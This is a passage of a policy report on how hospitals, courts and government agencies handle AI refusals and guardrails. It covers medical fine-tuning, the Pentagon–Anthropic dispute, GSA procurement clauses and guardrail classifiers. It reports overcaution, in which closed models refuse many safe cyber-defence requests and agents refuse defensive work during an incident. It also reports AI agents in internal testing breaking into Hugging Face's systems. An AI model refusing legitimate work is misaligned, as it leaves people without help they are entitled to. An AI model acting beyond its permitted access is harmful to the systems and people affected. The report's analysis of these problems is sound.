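| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | UltraMedical | 61.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.7% | Aloe Beta | 22.6% |

In 47.5% of all cases, UltraMedical gave unsafe guidance that was concrete enough for someone to act on, compared with 1.5% for the general Llama model.

*JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese-language test that pressures models over several turns of conversation, supports the same conclusion. Medical fine-tuning lowered Qwen3 8B's safety score from 5.60 to 4.50 and Qwen3 32B's from 6.40 to 4.85. The larger model's score fell more, so greater size did not prevent the decline.

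One likely reason is that medical training examples nearly always pair a question with a helpful answer. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) explains that training on clinical questions rewards a model for following instructions, which may weaken the refusals it learned earlier. Some models may also have had few refusals to begin with, because a team can start from the raw model, before the developer's safety training.

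The results conflict on individual models. UltraMedical did worst of the Llama versions in the table, but in the study of robotic attendants it was the model whose safety consistently improved, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe became less safe. The two tests used different requests and may have used different versions of the model. A hospital therefore has to test the exact file it plans to run, using the kind of requests it expects, because it can't rely on published results to tell whether a medical model is safe.

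Fine-tuning can also make a model's ordinary work worse. In Lausanne, clinicians found invented content in 11 of 20 translations by a medical version of Microsoft's Phi-4, compared with two of 20 by the original. The hospital's researchers attribute the poor translations to fine-tuning that had limited the medical version to short outputs.

### Why the error runs both ways

A nurse in an emergency department might ask at what level an overdose needs an antidote. If the model refuses, she has to look elsewhere while the patient waits. If it confidently gives the wrong number and nobody checks, the patient may get the wrong treatment. Similarly, when abuse is suspected, a clinician loses time if the model won't help document injuries, but a wrong guess about their cause could mislead investigators in a child-protection case. None of the benchmarks above measured delays or injuries among real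 patients, so nobody can yet say which error does more harm.

Developers' safety training isn't well suited to this problem because it mostly targets requests that sound malicious. *Balancing Safety and Helpfulness in Healthcare AI Assistants through Iterative Preference Alignment* (2025) gives examples in which four standard models tended to hedge on a request that was merely unethical but answer one that was dangerous in healthcare. It concludes that both safety behaviour and refusal style may need to be tuned for each use.

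The caution that matters most to a clinician may be asking for missing information, rather than refusing to answer. Suppose a patient's bowel cancer has spread, and the record doesn't show whether the tumour carries certain mutations. Some drugs work only in tumours without them, so the model should ask for the test. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, tested nine recent models on 2,005 cancer decisions, including 348 in which the model should have asked for missing information. Two models tuned for decisiveness, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, were three to five times as likely as the other seven to commit to a decision when it was unsafe to do so, and they didn't score higher overall.

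Those two models differ from the others in many ways, so tuning may not explain the whole gap. The study also didn't test the effect of removing a model's refusals. But its results give hospitals a reason to be careful about training a model to hedge less. Clinicians may find the answer "more information needed" as tiresome as a moral comment, but in a cancer clinic it can be correct. A hospital that wants fewer refusals should check separately that the model still asks for missing facts.

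### Staff and patients

About 40% of the harmful requests that Li and colleagues used are framed as professional or forensic questions, to catch models that defer to anyone who sounds like an expert. Inside a hospital, however, a person who claims to be a pharmacist usually is one, and the hospital can confirm it from the login. The hospital can then give pharmacists a model that discusses lethal doses and keep it off the public website. The best argument for letting the hospital set the rules for staff is that the model cannot tell by itself whether a user is really a pharmacist.

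Staff, unlike most patients, can also check an answer against the record or a reference work, though they won't always do it. Some of the Chinese deployments are already patient-facing, with 28 meant to coordinate appointments and six to educate patients.

For patients, the wording of a refusal matters as well as the decision to refuse. *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 32 people who had used general chatbots for mental-health support and 21 mental-health professionals, and interviewed 16 of them. On a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful, users rated the refusals they were shown at 3.64 on average and professionals at 4.07. Both averages are close to neutral, and with so few people the difference could be chance. The scenarios also came largely from online complaints. The interviews are more useful than the averages. Participants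 wanted the system to say beforehand what it could not help with, to keep a supportive tone when it declined, and to suggest help that suited the person's situation.

A hospital could supply some of this better than a developer, because it knows its own crisis line and opening hours. But it shouldn't simply give patients the staff model. Settings that let a toxicologist get information without needless warnings could give the same information to a suicidal patient who lacks the toxicologist's training.

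The size of the institution matters too. Bonn had specialist staff to examine its system. *Local Deployment of Open-Weight Language Models in Dermatology* (Nahm, Yin and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a practice with four clinicians could run a useful model on a workstation, at a one-time cost comparable to two years of cloud subscriptions. The paper favours local models for many tasks but warns that practices will govern them unevenly. A small practice may be able to afford the computer but not the staff to test the model's guardrails, so the developer's defaults may be the only ones it has.

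### When the hospital's tool becomes a medical device

A hospital that adapts a model can also become responsible for a medical device. In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation of 2017 covers software that its maker intends for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing or treating patients. This probably includes a tool that a hospital sets up to recommend drugs or doses, even if the developer released the underlying model for general use, because the hospital gave the tool its medical purpose. The regulation does not cover a chat window for correcting grammar.

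Article 5(5) of the regulation spares hospitals most of the usual requirements, including the CE mark, for devices they make and use themselves. In exchange, the hospital must

- meet the regulation's general safety and performance requirements,
- make and use the device under a suitable quality management system,
- justify why no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs at the appropriate level of performance,
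- document the device, publish a declaration about it, and review experience from clinical use,
- keep the device within its own legal entity and not make it on an industrial scale.

A hospital could therefore fine-tune a model to answer dosing questions that the original refused, but it would need evidence that the answers were good enough. It also couldn't simply pass the fine-tuned model to a hospital under different ownership. If a company already sold a suitable dosing tool, the exemption might not be available.

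In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a device, and guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how the agency interprets the conditions. The software must work with medical information but not analyse medical images or signals. It must support recommendations to a health professional, so a tool that advises patients directly doesn't qualify. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, instead of relying mainly on the software. This last condition is hard for a language model to meet because the model can support a wrong answer with a reference that doesn't exist, as users in Magdeburg found.

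Both laws classify a tool by its purpose and function, and neither mentions refusals. A hospital can therefore remove disclaimers from a translation tool without falling under the device rules, but those rules may apply if it has the same model recommend doses. Bonn limited its system to text support, and its compliance department classed the hospital as a deployer, not a provider, under the separate EU AI Act. Most of Bonn's ten prompts are clearly text support, but the one that applies radiology guidelines to a patient's findings and recommends what to do next is harder to classify.

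## Can a government agency insist on a model that does not refuse?

The courts and hospitals described so far had to deal with refusals themselves, by choosing a different model, rewording the system prompt or editing the weights. In March 2026 the US government tried to prevent refusals by contract, drafting a term that would bar AI systems sold to federal agencies from refusing work because of the supplier's own policies. A week earlier, it had ordered its agencies to stop using the products of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in a dispute over much the same question.

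### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, but the two later disagreed about what the military could do with Claude. The Pentagon wanted to use it for "all lawful purposes", including the most sensitive military and intelligence work, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Anthropic wanted to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Metz's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the government rejected any restrictions, citing national security.

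The government then did more than stop buying from Anthropic. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), President Trump and Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, acted against the company on 27 February and 3 March. They designated it a supply-chain risk, ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products permanently, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

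Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes, according to A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues*. The company argued that the government was punishing it for disagreeing with the administration, and that every federal contractor with unwelcome views was at risk.

The courts reached different results. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government-wide orders and the first designation in March. In August she ruled for Anthropic, calling the government's record of its reasons "slim". In Washington, the federal appeals court refused in April to suspend the second designation. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a conflict.

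On 25 September the Washington court upheld that designation by two votes to one. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas found in the majority opinion that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to treat Claude's continued presence in its systems as a national-security risk. The ruling supports restrictions on the military's own use of Claude and on contractors' use of it for Pentagon work, which are much narrower than the original ban on all business. Anthropic said it was considering further review, and Axios expected the government to appeal against the August decision.

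Civilian agencies can buy Claude again. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for much of the federal government, restored Anthropic's status in April. In October it expanded its agreement with Anthropic to give agencies a 40% discount on usage, according to *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026).

The two courts had to decide whether the government could lawfully treat Anthropic as a security risk, not who should set a model's limits. Nobody disputed that the Pentagon could buy from someone else, or that Anthropic could decline to sell. The dispute also concerned promises about use rather than Claude's trained refusals, whereas GSA's draft clause dealt with refusals directly.

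### A clause against refusals

GSA published the draft on 6 March 2026. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* presents the Anthropic dispute as the background to the draft. But the draft is dated February 2026, so GSA had probably begun work on it before the orders against the company.

GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), numbered 552.239-7001 in the agency's purchasing rules, would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use a supplier's AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" until the contract ended. It would also have barred the system from refusing to "produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the supplier's "discretionary policies", but suppliers would not have had to retrain the model or alter its weights.

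The clause also overrode any conflicting supplier terms. *GSA's New AI Clause*, a commentary by the law firm Baker Botts, says, "If your terms of service disagree, the clause wins." A supplier could still have put exclusions like Anthropic's in its standard terms, but they would have had no force in a contract that contained the clause.

Several other provisions affected guardrails:

- Contractors could use only American AI systems. The ban on foreign AI extended to any component "manufactured, developed, or controlled by non-U.S. entities".
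- The supplier's staff could look at government data only when strictly necessary to provide the system or respond to an incident. GSA called this "eyes off" handling.
- The supplier had to tell the government within seven days of identifying a change that materially weakened safety guardrails affecting lawful use.
- The government could test the system at any time with its own benchmarks, which it did not have to disclose.

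The "eyes off" handling rule would have left little room for the kind of monitoring Microsoft does on its hosted service, where employees may read flagged conversations. A supplier would therefore have lost much of its ability to notice misuse, as well as its right to block it.

Under the draft's last paragraph, the agency and the supplier could agree to revise the no-refusal rule for an individual order, but not the ban on foreign AI. A supplier with something an agency badly wanted could therefore have negotiated to keep some of its policies, but a Chinese or French model would have been excluded even if both parties wanted it.

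### What the exception for weights left in place

GSA did not define "discretionary policies". Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026) reads the rule as limiting filters and other guardrails that operate while the model is answering, unless the law requires them. On this reading, a supplier would have had to remove a filter that enforced its own policy, and probably any similar instruction in a system prompt. The supplier could have kept refusals that the model learned in training.

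Users would find it hard to tell whether a refusal came from a company filter or from the model's training. An analyst might ask for an explanation of some malware and be refused. The supplier would have broken the contract if a company filter blocked the request, but would have had no duty to fix a refusal that came from training. A supplier could also have kept a forbidden rule by training it into the next version of the model rather than using a filter.

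Still, GSA had good reason not to demand changes to the weights. Ward & Berry's *Navigating the GSA’s Proposed AI Procurement Clause* argues that developers build safety into a model during training, so it is difficult to separate or disable cleanly. The Swiss experiment with Llama 3.3 supports this, since the edit that stopped the model from refusing criminal texts also made it far more willing to help with harmful requests. A contract requiring every supplier to make such an edit would have spread that side effect across the government, including to agencies that had never had trouble with refusals.

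The exception still allowed anyone to change the weights voluntarily. The draft treated fine-tuning done specifically for the government as "custom development", which the government would own, so an agency could have paid for a version of a model that refused less. It would have needed the developer's cooperation to modify a closed model, but its own staff or any competent contractor could have modified an open-weight one.

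### What became of the clause

After suppliers objected, GSA extended the comment deadline from 20 March to 3 April and left the clause out of its next contract update. It published a new draft on 17 June. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) compares the two versions.

| | March draft | June draft |
|---|---|---|
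| Permitted use | Any lawful government purpose | The purposes and scope of the particular contract or order |
| Refusals | Forbidden if based on the supplier's discretionary policies | No such rule; the licence covers commercially available features |
| Foreign AI | Forbidden, including components | Contractors must "maximize the use of" models under US control; incidental foreign components allowed if they add no risk of foreign control |
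| Truthfulness and political neutrality | Supplier must make "commercial efforts" | Supplier must ensure both |
| Exceptions for a single order | By agreement between agency and supplier, for some paragraphs | Only with the contracting officer's written authorisation |

Refusals could still have caused problems for suppliers under the June draft, which barred them from manipulating answers in favour of an ideology. An official might have judged a model ideological because it avoided a political subject. Pullin and colleagues advised contractors to check how their models handled sensitive questions and to record any government-relevant requests the models declined.

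GSA issued the final version at the end of September as a "class deviation", a policy that takes effect before formal rulemaking. Contracting officers could use it immediately, and it became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) lists the policy's main terms and does not mention the no-refusal rule returning. The supplier now has to use "reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritise accuracy and objectivity. It must still report changes that materially weaken guardrails within seven days. The government keeps its right to test the model, including for "unsolicited ideological content", and can suspend the model's use at any time.

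These powers give an agency some influence over a supplier's guardrails, even without a rule against refusals. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, said in *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) that the text leaves "a little bit of room" for an official to try to coerce a supplier, though less than the earlier drafts did. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objected that "ideological content" could mean very different things to different people.

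An agency can still ask a supplier for fewer refusals and choose another supplier if it declines. The attempt to make this a standard condition of federal purchasing lasted from March to June.

### Refusals in cyber defence

An agency that does cyber defence, for example, might want a model that does not refuse. People who protect a network need to understand how an attack works, and often have to reproduce it to confirm that a system is vulnerable. Their requests to a model therefore look much like an attacker's.

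*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models. When Hugging Face tried to use leading AI agents in its response, they refused to help with critical defensive work, so the company switched to open-weight models that it hosted itself. Hugging Face is a private company with a commercial interest in such models, but a government team under attack would have the same problem, and it could not wait for a supplier to review its policies.

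Saebo and colleagues also measured how common such refusals are. They took 430 tasks based on known software flaws and split each into three requests. The first was to find and explain the flaw. The second was to produce a proof of concept, a minimal demonstration that the flaw is real. The third was to produce an exploit, which uses the flaw to do something unauthorised, such as running code on someone else's server. The models worked on isolated copies of the software with no internet access.

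The researchers counted all explanations as safe and all exploits as risky. Proofs of concept were harder to classify because some only crash a program, while others complete most of the steps of an attack. Three security experts rated each one on a four-point scale, with higher ratings for those that left an attacker less to do. The researchers counted the lower two ratings as safe and the upper two as risky.

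Researchers tested seven closed models and three open-weight ones. Five of the closed models refused every risky request but also refused between 28% and 62% of the safe ones. The other two closed models carried out some risky requests and were poor at telling low-risk proofs of concept from high-risk ones. The open-weight models rarely refused anything. They also had the highest success rates on the tasks that the researchers could check automatically, at 62–68% for safe requests and 59–64% for risky ones.

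None of the ten models separated safe proofs of concept from risky ones as the experts did, and the experts also found the distinction difficult. Their ratings differed in 17.6% of paired comparisons. Even a perfectly trained model would sometimes get this judgment wrong when working from a written request.

A proof of concept from the riskiest level gives real help with an attack. In a separate experiment, the researchers gave two open-weight models a working proof of concept and asked for an exploit. With one from the riskiest level, DeepSeek's model succeeded in 26 of 27 tasks, compared with 15 without one. Xiaomi's MiMo improved from 21 to 26.

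For a government security team, the closed models' refusal of more than a quarter of safe requests is a serious defect. The March clause would have fixed only part of it, because some of those refusals presumably came from training, which suppliers could have left unchanged. The clause would also have applied to risky requests, as long as the agency's purpose was lawful. A team that tests its own agency's defences may have every right to write an exploit, which makes this less alarming. *CyberDualEval* classifies requests by what the result could do, so a supplier also has to judge who is asking.

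An agency can make that judgment more easily than a supplier can. It knows which employees are on the security team and which systems they may attack, just as a hospital knows which of its staff are pharmacists. It could give the team a permissive open-weight model on an isolated network and keep stricter models for everyone else. But a dishonest employee or someone with a stolen password could use the same model to do harm, and its maker would have no way to notice.

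### An agency with its own copy

An agency that runs an open-weight model on its own premises does not need a contract clause forbidding refusals, because it can choose a model that refuses little or modify one that refuses too much. No supplier can block its requests or close its account. The model's licence may still forbid certain uses, but the developer can't see whether the agency complies.

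GSA's clause also has less effect here. It is a term in AI contracts, so it applies when a contractor supplies the open-weight model. If an agency's own staff download and run the model, there is no contractor to report a weakened guardrail, and the staff may have weakened it themselves.

The agency also loses the supplier as a check on its decisions. Anthropic's objections turned a disagreement over military use into a public dispute that two courts examined. If the Pentagon had relied on an open-weight model, it would not have needed anyone's permission. Any disagreement about surveillance or autonomous weapons might have stayed inside the department, and a few engineers could have removed the relevant refusals without anyone outside knowing.

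This check is weaker than it may seem. A supplier can object only to uses it knows about, and the "eyes off" rule would have hidden most of them from it even on a hosted service. A supplier that objects may also lose the contract to a competitor that doesn't. Anthropic's case suggests that the check works mainly during negotiations, when the agency has to say what it wants to do, and an agency with its own copy of the model doesn't have to negotiate.

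### Which open-weight models may an agency use?

In practice, an American agency can't choose freely among open-weight models, because many of the permissive ones are Chinese. Alibaba's Qwen3 refused none of the Swiss court's texts, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi made the two models in the exploit experiment. The March draft would have excluded all of them from GSA contracts, along with European models such as Apertus.

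Large technology companies, including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia, objected to the possible exclusion of open-source AI, as Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. The final clause partly accommodates open-source AI, but accommodates open-weight models less. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert by the law firm Wiley, explains that GSA now distinguishes open-weight models from "fully open" ones, whose training data and code are also public. For fully open models, contractors do not have to pass the requirements on foreign origin and control down to subcontractors, but this exception does not cover open-weight models.

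This makes some sense, because outsiders can use the data and code to examine how a model came to behave as it does, whereas the weights alone are very hard to interpret. However, most of the models that institutions run are open-weight only.

An agency limited to American models would find refusals harder to avoid. One option would be to use a model like Google's Gemma for sensitive texts and put up with the warnings. If no American model suited its work, the agency would have a stronger reason to fine-tune or edit one, which carries risks.

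### Is "lawful" enough of a limit?

The case for letting agencies use a model for "any lawful purpose" rests on democratic accountability. Legislatures and courts decide what a government may do, and voters can replace the people in charge. Nobody elected the staff who write an AI company's policies, and the company can change them whenever it likes. A supplier that blocks a lawful investigation in effect overrules the legislature that authorised it.

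This argument is strongest where the law is clear and someone other than the agency applies it, but often neither condition holds. From 2006 the National Security Agency collected Americans' phone records in bulk under a broad reading of the Patriot Act that a secret court had approved. The public found out in 2013, and in 2015 a federal appeals court held in *ACLU v. Clapper* that the statute had never authorised the programme. For about nine years before that ruling, officials could have told any supplier that this use was lawful, and most of those officials would have believed it.

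The Anthropic dispute shows how long such questions take to settle. The government acted in February and March as though all its measures against the company were lawful. A judge ruled in August that some were not, and in September another court upheld a measure that rested on a different statute. Anthropic had the money and motive to sue, but people under surveillance usually don't know they have a reason to.

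AI also weakens some old legal limits, because they depended on how much work officers could do. An officer may generally read what someone has posted in public, but a few officers could never read everything that everyone has posted, and a model can come much closer. The law may permit each step even if no legislature has considered their combined effect, so a model that does whatever is lawful could do things that nobody decided to allow.

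A developer's refusals are a poor remedy for this. A request doesn't establish whether a judge has signed a warrant, so a model may refuse a lawful task and carry out an unlawful one that looks routine. Anthropic's two exclusions were more useful than trained refusals in this respect, because people could argue about the specific uses they ruled out before the system was in place.

GSA's June draft offered another way to do this. It would have limited the licence to the purposes in the contract, so an agency would have had to state what it wanted the model for. A security team could have listed malware analysis and tests of its own network, and a supplier could have agreed to remove the filters that interfered with them. An agency that wanted the model for mass surveillance would have had to list that separately, in a document that auditors and members of Congress might read. An agency that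 downloads a model has no such contract, so it would have to write down the permitted uses itself and give someone the authority to enforce them.

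## How can an institution set guardrails of its own?

An agency that has listed the permitted uses of its model still has to make the system follow the list. It can do this without changing the weights, by controlling who can access the model and by checking requests and answers. Courts and hospitals can do the same, and much of the software is free to download.

These outer layers are better at adding refusals than at removing them. A filter can block a request the model would have answered, but it can't make the model answer one that its training leads it to refuse. A system prompt can reduce refusals, though unpredictably. An institution that wants few refusals and firm limits could therefore start with a model that seldom refuses in its field and add its own restrictions.

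### Writing the policy

A refusal policy needs to be more literal when software applies it than when staff do. The course notes *GPT‑OSS‑Safeguard* advise writers to define their terms, list what breaks the rule and what doesn't, give examples of both, and avoid vague qualifiers. They also recommend sending doubtful cases to manual review and keeping the policy to about 400 to 600 tokens, which is less than a page.

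In a criminal court, a rule against "sexual content" would cover a large part of the files. A usable rule would depend on what staff ask the model to do, rather than on the subject. It could permit them to translate or summarise any document in the case system, however disturbing, and forbid requests for advice on committing an offence. For example, staff could ask the model to translate a victim's statement but not to write a threatening letter to a witness. A court could copy the layout of the ready-made policies OpenAI publishes for services that teenagers use, but not much of their content, which covers subjects such as graphic violence and dangerous challenges.

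In cyber defence, separating subject from task doesn't help much, because attackers and defenders often make the same request. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, propose rating each request on five scales:

- offensive action contribution, or how much of an attack the answer would carry out,
- offensive risk, or how much harm that attack could do,
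- technical complexity, or how much expertise the answer contains,
- defensive benefit, or how much the answer could improve security,
- expected frequency for legitimate users, or how often defenders ask for such things.

The ratings don't depend on the purpose a user states, because anyone can invent one. In an example from the paper, three leading models refused a request with one introduction but carried out the same task when the introduction changed.

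A policy then consists of thresholds on these scales, which each organisation can set differently. Linder and colleagues give three example policies. The most restrictive allows only requests with low offensive risk and at least moderate defensive benefit, while the other two use all five ratings.

| Request | Permissive policy | Stricter policy | Most restrictive policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review the settings of an organisation's internet address records and suggest safer ones | Allowed | Allowed | Refused |
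| Stop a network monitor from raising alerts about one range of addresses | Allowed | Refused | Refused |

Experts rated both requests as medium risk, so the most restrictive policy refuses both. The second would help a possible attack slightly more and help defence less. An administrator might want to silence alerts about a nightly backup, but an intruder copying files at night would also want those alerts silenced. Linder and colleagues don't recommend any of the three policies, and they expect the most restrictive one to block many useful defensive requests.

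Linder and colleagues suggest giving more access to users whose identity the provider has verified more thoroughly. An agency has usually verified its own staff already, so it could apply the permissive policy to its security team.

The framework helps people write and compare policies, but it isn't a working filter. Experts rated the requests by hand and sometimes disagreed, and the paper leaves automatic rating to others. The framework also treats each request separately, so an attacker could split a job into several requests that each look harmless.

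### The path of a request

Suppose a hospital pharmacist asks the local model what dose of a sedative would stop a patient's breathing. The system gets the pharmacist's role from the login, not from a claim in the request, and selects the policy, model and records for that role.

The software then adds the system prompt, which can describe the pharmacy's work and permit questions about toxic doses. The hospital has to test the wording on its own model, because the gains Wuhrmann and colleagues saw with a court prompt are uncertain.

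Before the request reaches the model, a policy classifier can compare it with the rules for pharmacists. The pharmacist is most likely to have trouble at this step, because the question sounds more dangerous than the answer. Llama Guard wrongly blocked similar exam questions in the study by Li and colleagues.

If the request passes, the model answers it unless its training leads it to refuse. The hospital can let staff send a refused request to a second local model, as the Swiss court does with its menu of models.

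A classifier can check the user's request, the model's answer, or both. According to NVIDIA's page for Llama Guard 4, Meta's current filter, checking requests stops unsafe material earlier, while checking answers gives the model a chance to handle a dangerous request safely. In internal tests, request checks prevented more unsafe answers but also raised the refusal rate more. A hospital might therefore check only the answers for trained staff, who mostly ask legitimate questions, and use both checks on a public website.

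An institution can also check a model's answers for errors. IBM's Granite Guardian, for example, has built-in criteria for identifying invented statements in answers based on retrieved documents. Checking for errors may be more useful to a hospital than checking for misuse, since the hospitals described earlier reported trouble mainly with wrong answers.

The system then logs the request, the answer, any flag and the version of the policy that applied. These logs contain the same confidential material as the files, so the hospital has to limit who can read them and for how long. Auditors may need them later.

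Finally, a person reviews the flagged cases. The reviewer has to understand pharmacology and have permission to see the patient's record, so most IT staff would not qualify. When a flag turns out to be wrong, the hospital can add the case to the policy as an example of a permitted request.

The hospital also has to decide whether a flag blocks the answer, holds it until someone has reviewed it, or lets it through and records it. Software may come with a default. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a connector that blocks the text if it can't read a verdict from the classifier. This is sensible for a public chatbot, but in an emergency department it would make a software fault look like a refusal.

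No single step is reliable enough on its own. *RePolicy* (2026), which presents a policy checker for AI agents, advises against using the checker alone in high-stakes settings and recommends combining it with access control, logging and human oversight.

### Fixed categories or a written policy?

Older policy classifiers learn from thousands of examples that people have labelled safe or unsafe. OpenAI explains that these classifiers infer the rules from the examples without being given the policy, so changing a rule means retraining them. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard instead takes a written policy and the text to check, and produces a verdict with its reasoning. An institution can change the rules by editing the policy.

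Two of Llama Guard 4's 14 fixed categories could flag legitimate work in a hospital or court. One covers specialised medical, legal or financial advice, which is much of what a hospital or a court's legal staff might ask for. Another covers answers that "contain, describe, enable, encourage, or endorse" the sexual abuse of children. A faithful translation of a judgment in an abuse case does describe it, so flagging the translation would be a correct use of the category. The filter names the category behind each flag, so a hospital could ignore flags for specialised advice, but a court could hardly ignore every flag for child abuse, because some might point to real misuse.

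On Meta's own English test, Llama Guard 4 caught 69% of unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 11% of safe ones. Across seven other languages, including French, German and Italian, it caught an average of 43% and wrongly flagged 3%. At those rates, a Swiss court using it would get fewer wrong flags than a court working in English, but the filter would miss more than half of the unsafe answers.

Granite Guardian used to be a fixed-category filter, but it now also accepts criteria that the user writes. According to *Granite Guardian 4.1 8B*, a copy of IBM's model card, the new version scored 0.844 on a test of instructions with several requirements, up from 0.458. But the test covers requirements such as length and format, so the score is weak evidence of how well the model would apply a refusal policy. Ollama's *Granite Guardian 4.1* adds that the model works only in English and that users should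 test their own criteria before relying on them.

The ability to read a policy doesn't guarantee that a classifier applies it correctly. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which the models checked each text against several policies at once and had to get every verdict right. The larger model managed this 46.3% of the time and the smaller one 43.6%. Both did better on two public tests with simpler judgments, where their F1 scores were between 79% and 83%. (F1 combines the share of harmful items that a filter catches with the share of its flags that are right.)

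In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) tested what makes a policy hard to apply. They wrote policies for 1,000 conversations and asked each classifier to name exactly which rules each conversation broke. The simple policies had about 16 independent rules. The harder ones had about 29, including exceptions that cancelled a rule and conditions that made one stricter.

| Classifier and method | Exactly right, independent rules | Exactly right, with exceptions and conditions |
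|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy at once | 38.6% | 2.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.5, whole policy at once | 54.0% | 35.3% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% |

Each conversation broke five or six rules on average, and missing any of them counted as failure. A hospital that only needs to know whether to flag a conversation has an easier task. Still, the fall from 38.6% to 2.0% is a strong reason to avoid long policies full of exceptions. Checking one rule at a time nearly solves this problem for gpt-oss-safeguard, but someone has to place each exception next to the rule it changes, and the classifier has to run about 29 times instead of once.

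A simpler solution is to set a separate policy for each role. If a rule forbids discussing lethal doses except with pharmacists, the classifier may misapply the exception. If the user's login determines the policy, the hospital can leave the rule out of the pharmacists' version.

OpenAI lists other weaknesses. The reasoning behind a verdict can include invented content that doesn't match the policy, so a reviewer can't rely on it as an explanation. The company tested the models in 14 languages, but only on general-knowledge questions, so the results don't show how well they classify French or German text. The models are slow and need a lot of computing power. For some of its own launches, OpenAI has spent up to 16% of its total computing power on this kind of safety reasoning. In some areas, it reduces the load by using a small, fast classifier to pick out relevant text for the slower one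 to examine.

The Mozilla.ai connector gives a yes-or-no verdict with no calibrated score. An institution that gets too many wrong flags therefore has to reword the policy and test it again, rather than just raise a threshold.

### Filters for specialist work

OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still beat gpt-oss-safeguard. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trained one on about 57,000 examples, including roughly 20,000 from finance, medicine and law. The classifier reached an F1 score of 93.3% on requests from those fields, compared with 71.1% for Llama Guard 3. When trained without the specialist examples, it scored 85.3%.

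ExpGuard had some advantage because its creators made the training and test examples in the same way. They also designed the test to reveal harm hidden in technical language, such as a request to conceal the "haircuts" (reductions for risk) in an asset valuation. The test is therefore a weaker measure of how often a guardrail flags text wrongly, which is the main problem for a criminal court. Few courts have 20,000 labelled examples, though several could build a collection together.

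*Poly-Guard* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also tests how often filters flag harmless requests, using harmful requests rewritten as harmless ones on the same subject. On legal requests, the F1 scores of 19 filters ranged from 0% to 80.2%, and an older version of Granite Guardian scored highest. Llama Guard 4 scored 56.6% and caught 65.8% of the harmful requests, which implies that about half of its flags were wrong.

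Filters sometimes flag text wrongly because they confuse mentioning something with approving of it. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports this problem in its own classifier, and Zhang and colleagues saw even GPT-5.5 treat a quoted or denied statement as the chatbot's own opinion. Court judgments consist largely of such statements, since they report what the accused did and what witnesses said about it.

A borrowed filter also brings its maker's priorities into the institution. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) examined sentences that several simpler filters had passed. Of those that Alibaba's Qwen3Guard then classified as unsafe, 22.8% fell under "politically sensitive topics". A ministry that replaced a developer's refusals with this filter might end up with another company's refusals instead.

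### How many flags can people review?

The following example is illustrative, and its figures are invented. Suppose a court's staff send 10,000 requests a month to a local model, and 10 of them are misuse, such as a clerk looking up a neighbour's case. A filter catches 90% of the misuse and wrongly flags 2% of everything else. The number of flags is then

10 × 0.90 + 9,990 × 0.02 = 9 + 199.8, or about 209.

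Only 9 of the 209 flags catch misuse, even though the filter correctly passes 98% of harmless requests. There are 999 harmless requests for each case of misuse, so even a small error rate produces mostly wrong flags. If the court's violent and sexual texts cause the filter to flag 15% of harmless requests, reviewers get about 1,500 flags containing the same 9 cases.

The table adds a version with Llama Guard 4's published English rates and assumes that a reviewer needs three minutes per flag.

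| Misuse caught | Wrong-flag rate | Flags a month | Real cases among them | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 209 | 9 | 10 hours |
| 69% | 11% | 1,106 | 7 | 55 hours |
| 90% | 15% | 1,508 | 9 | 75 hours |

Published tests may overstate how often guardrails err on harmless requests in everyday use, because their harmless examples are often harder than ordinary requests. This may not apply to a criminal court, whose ordinary requests are hard too.

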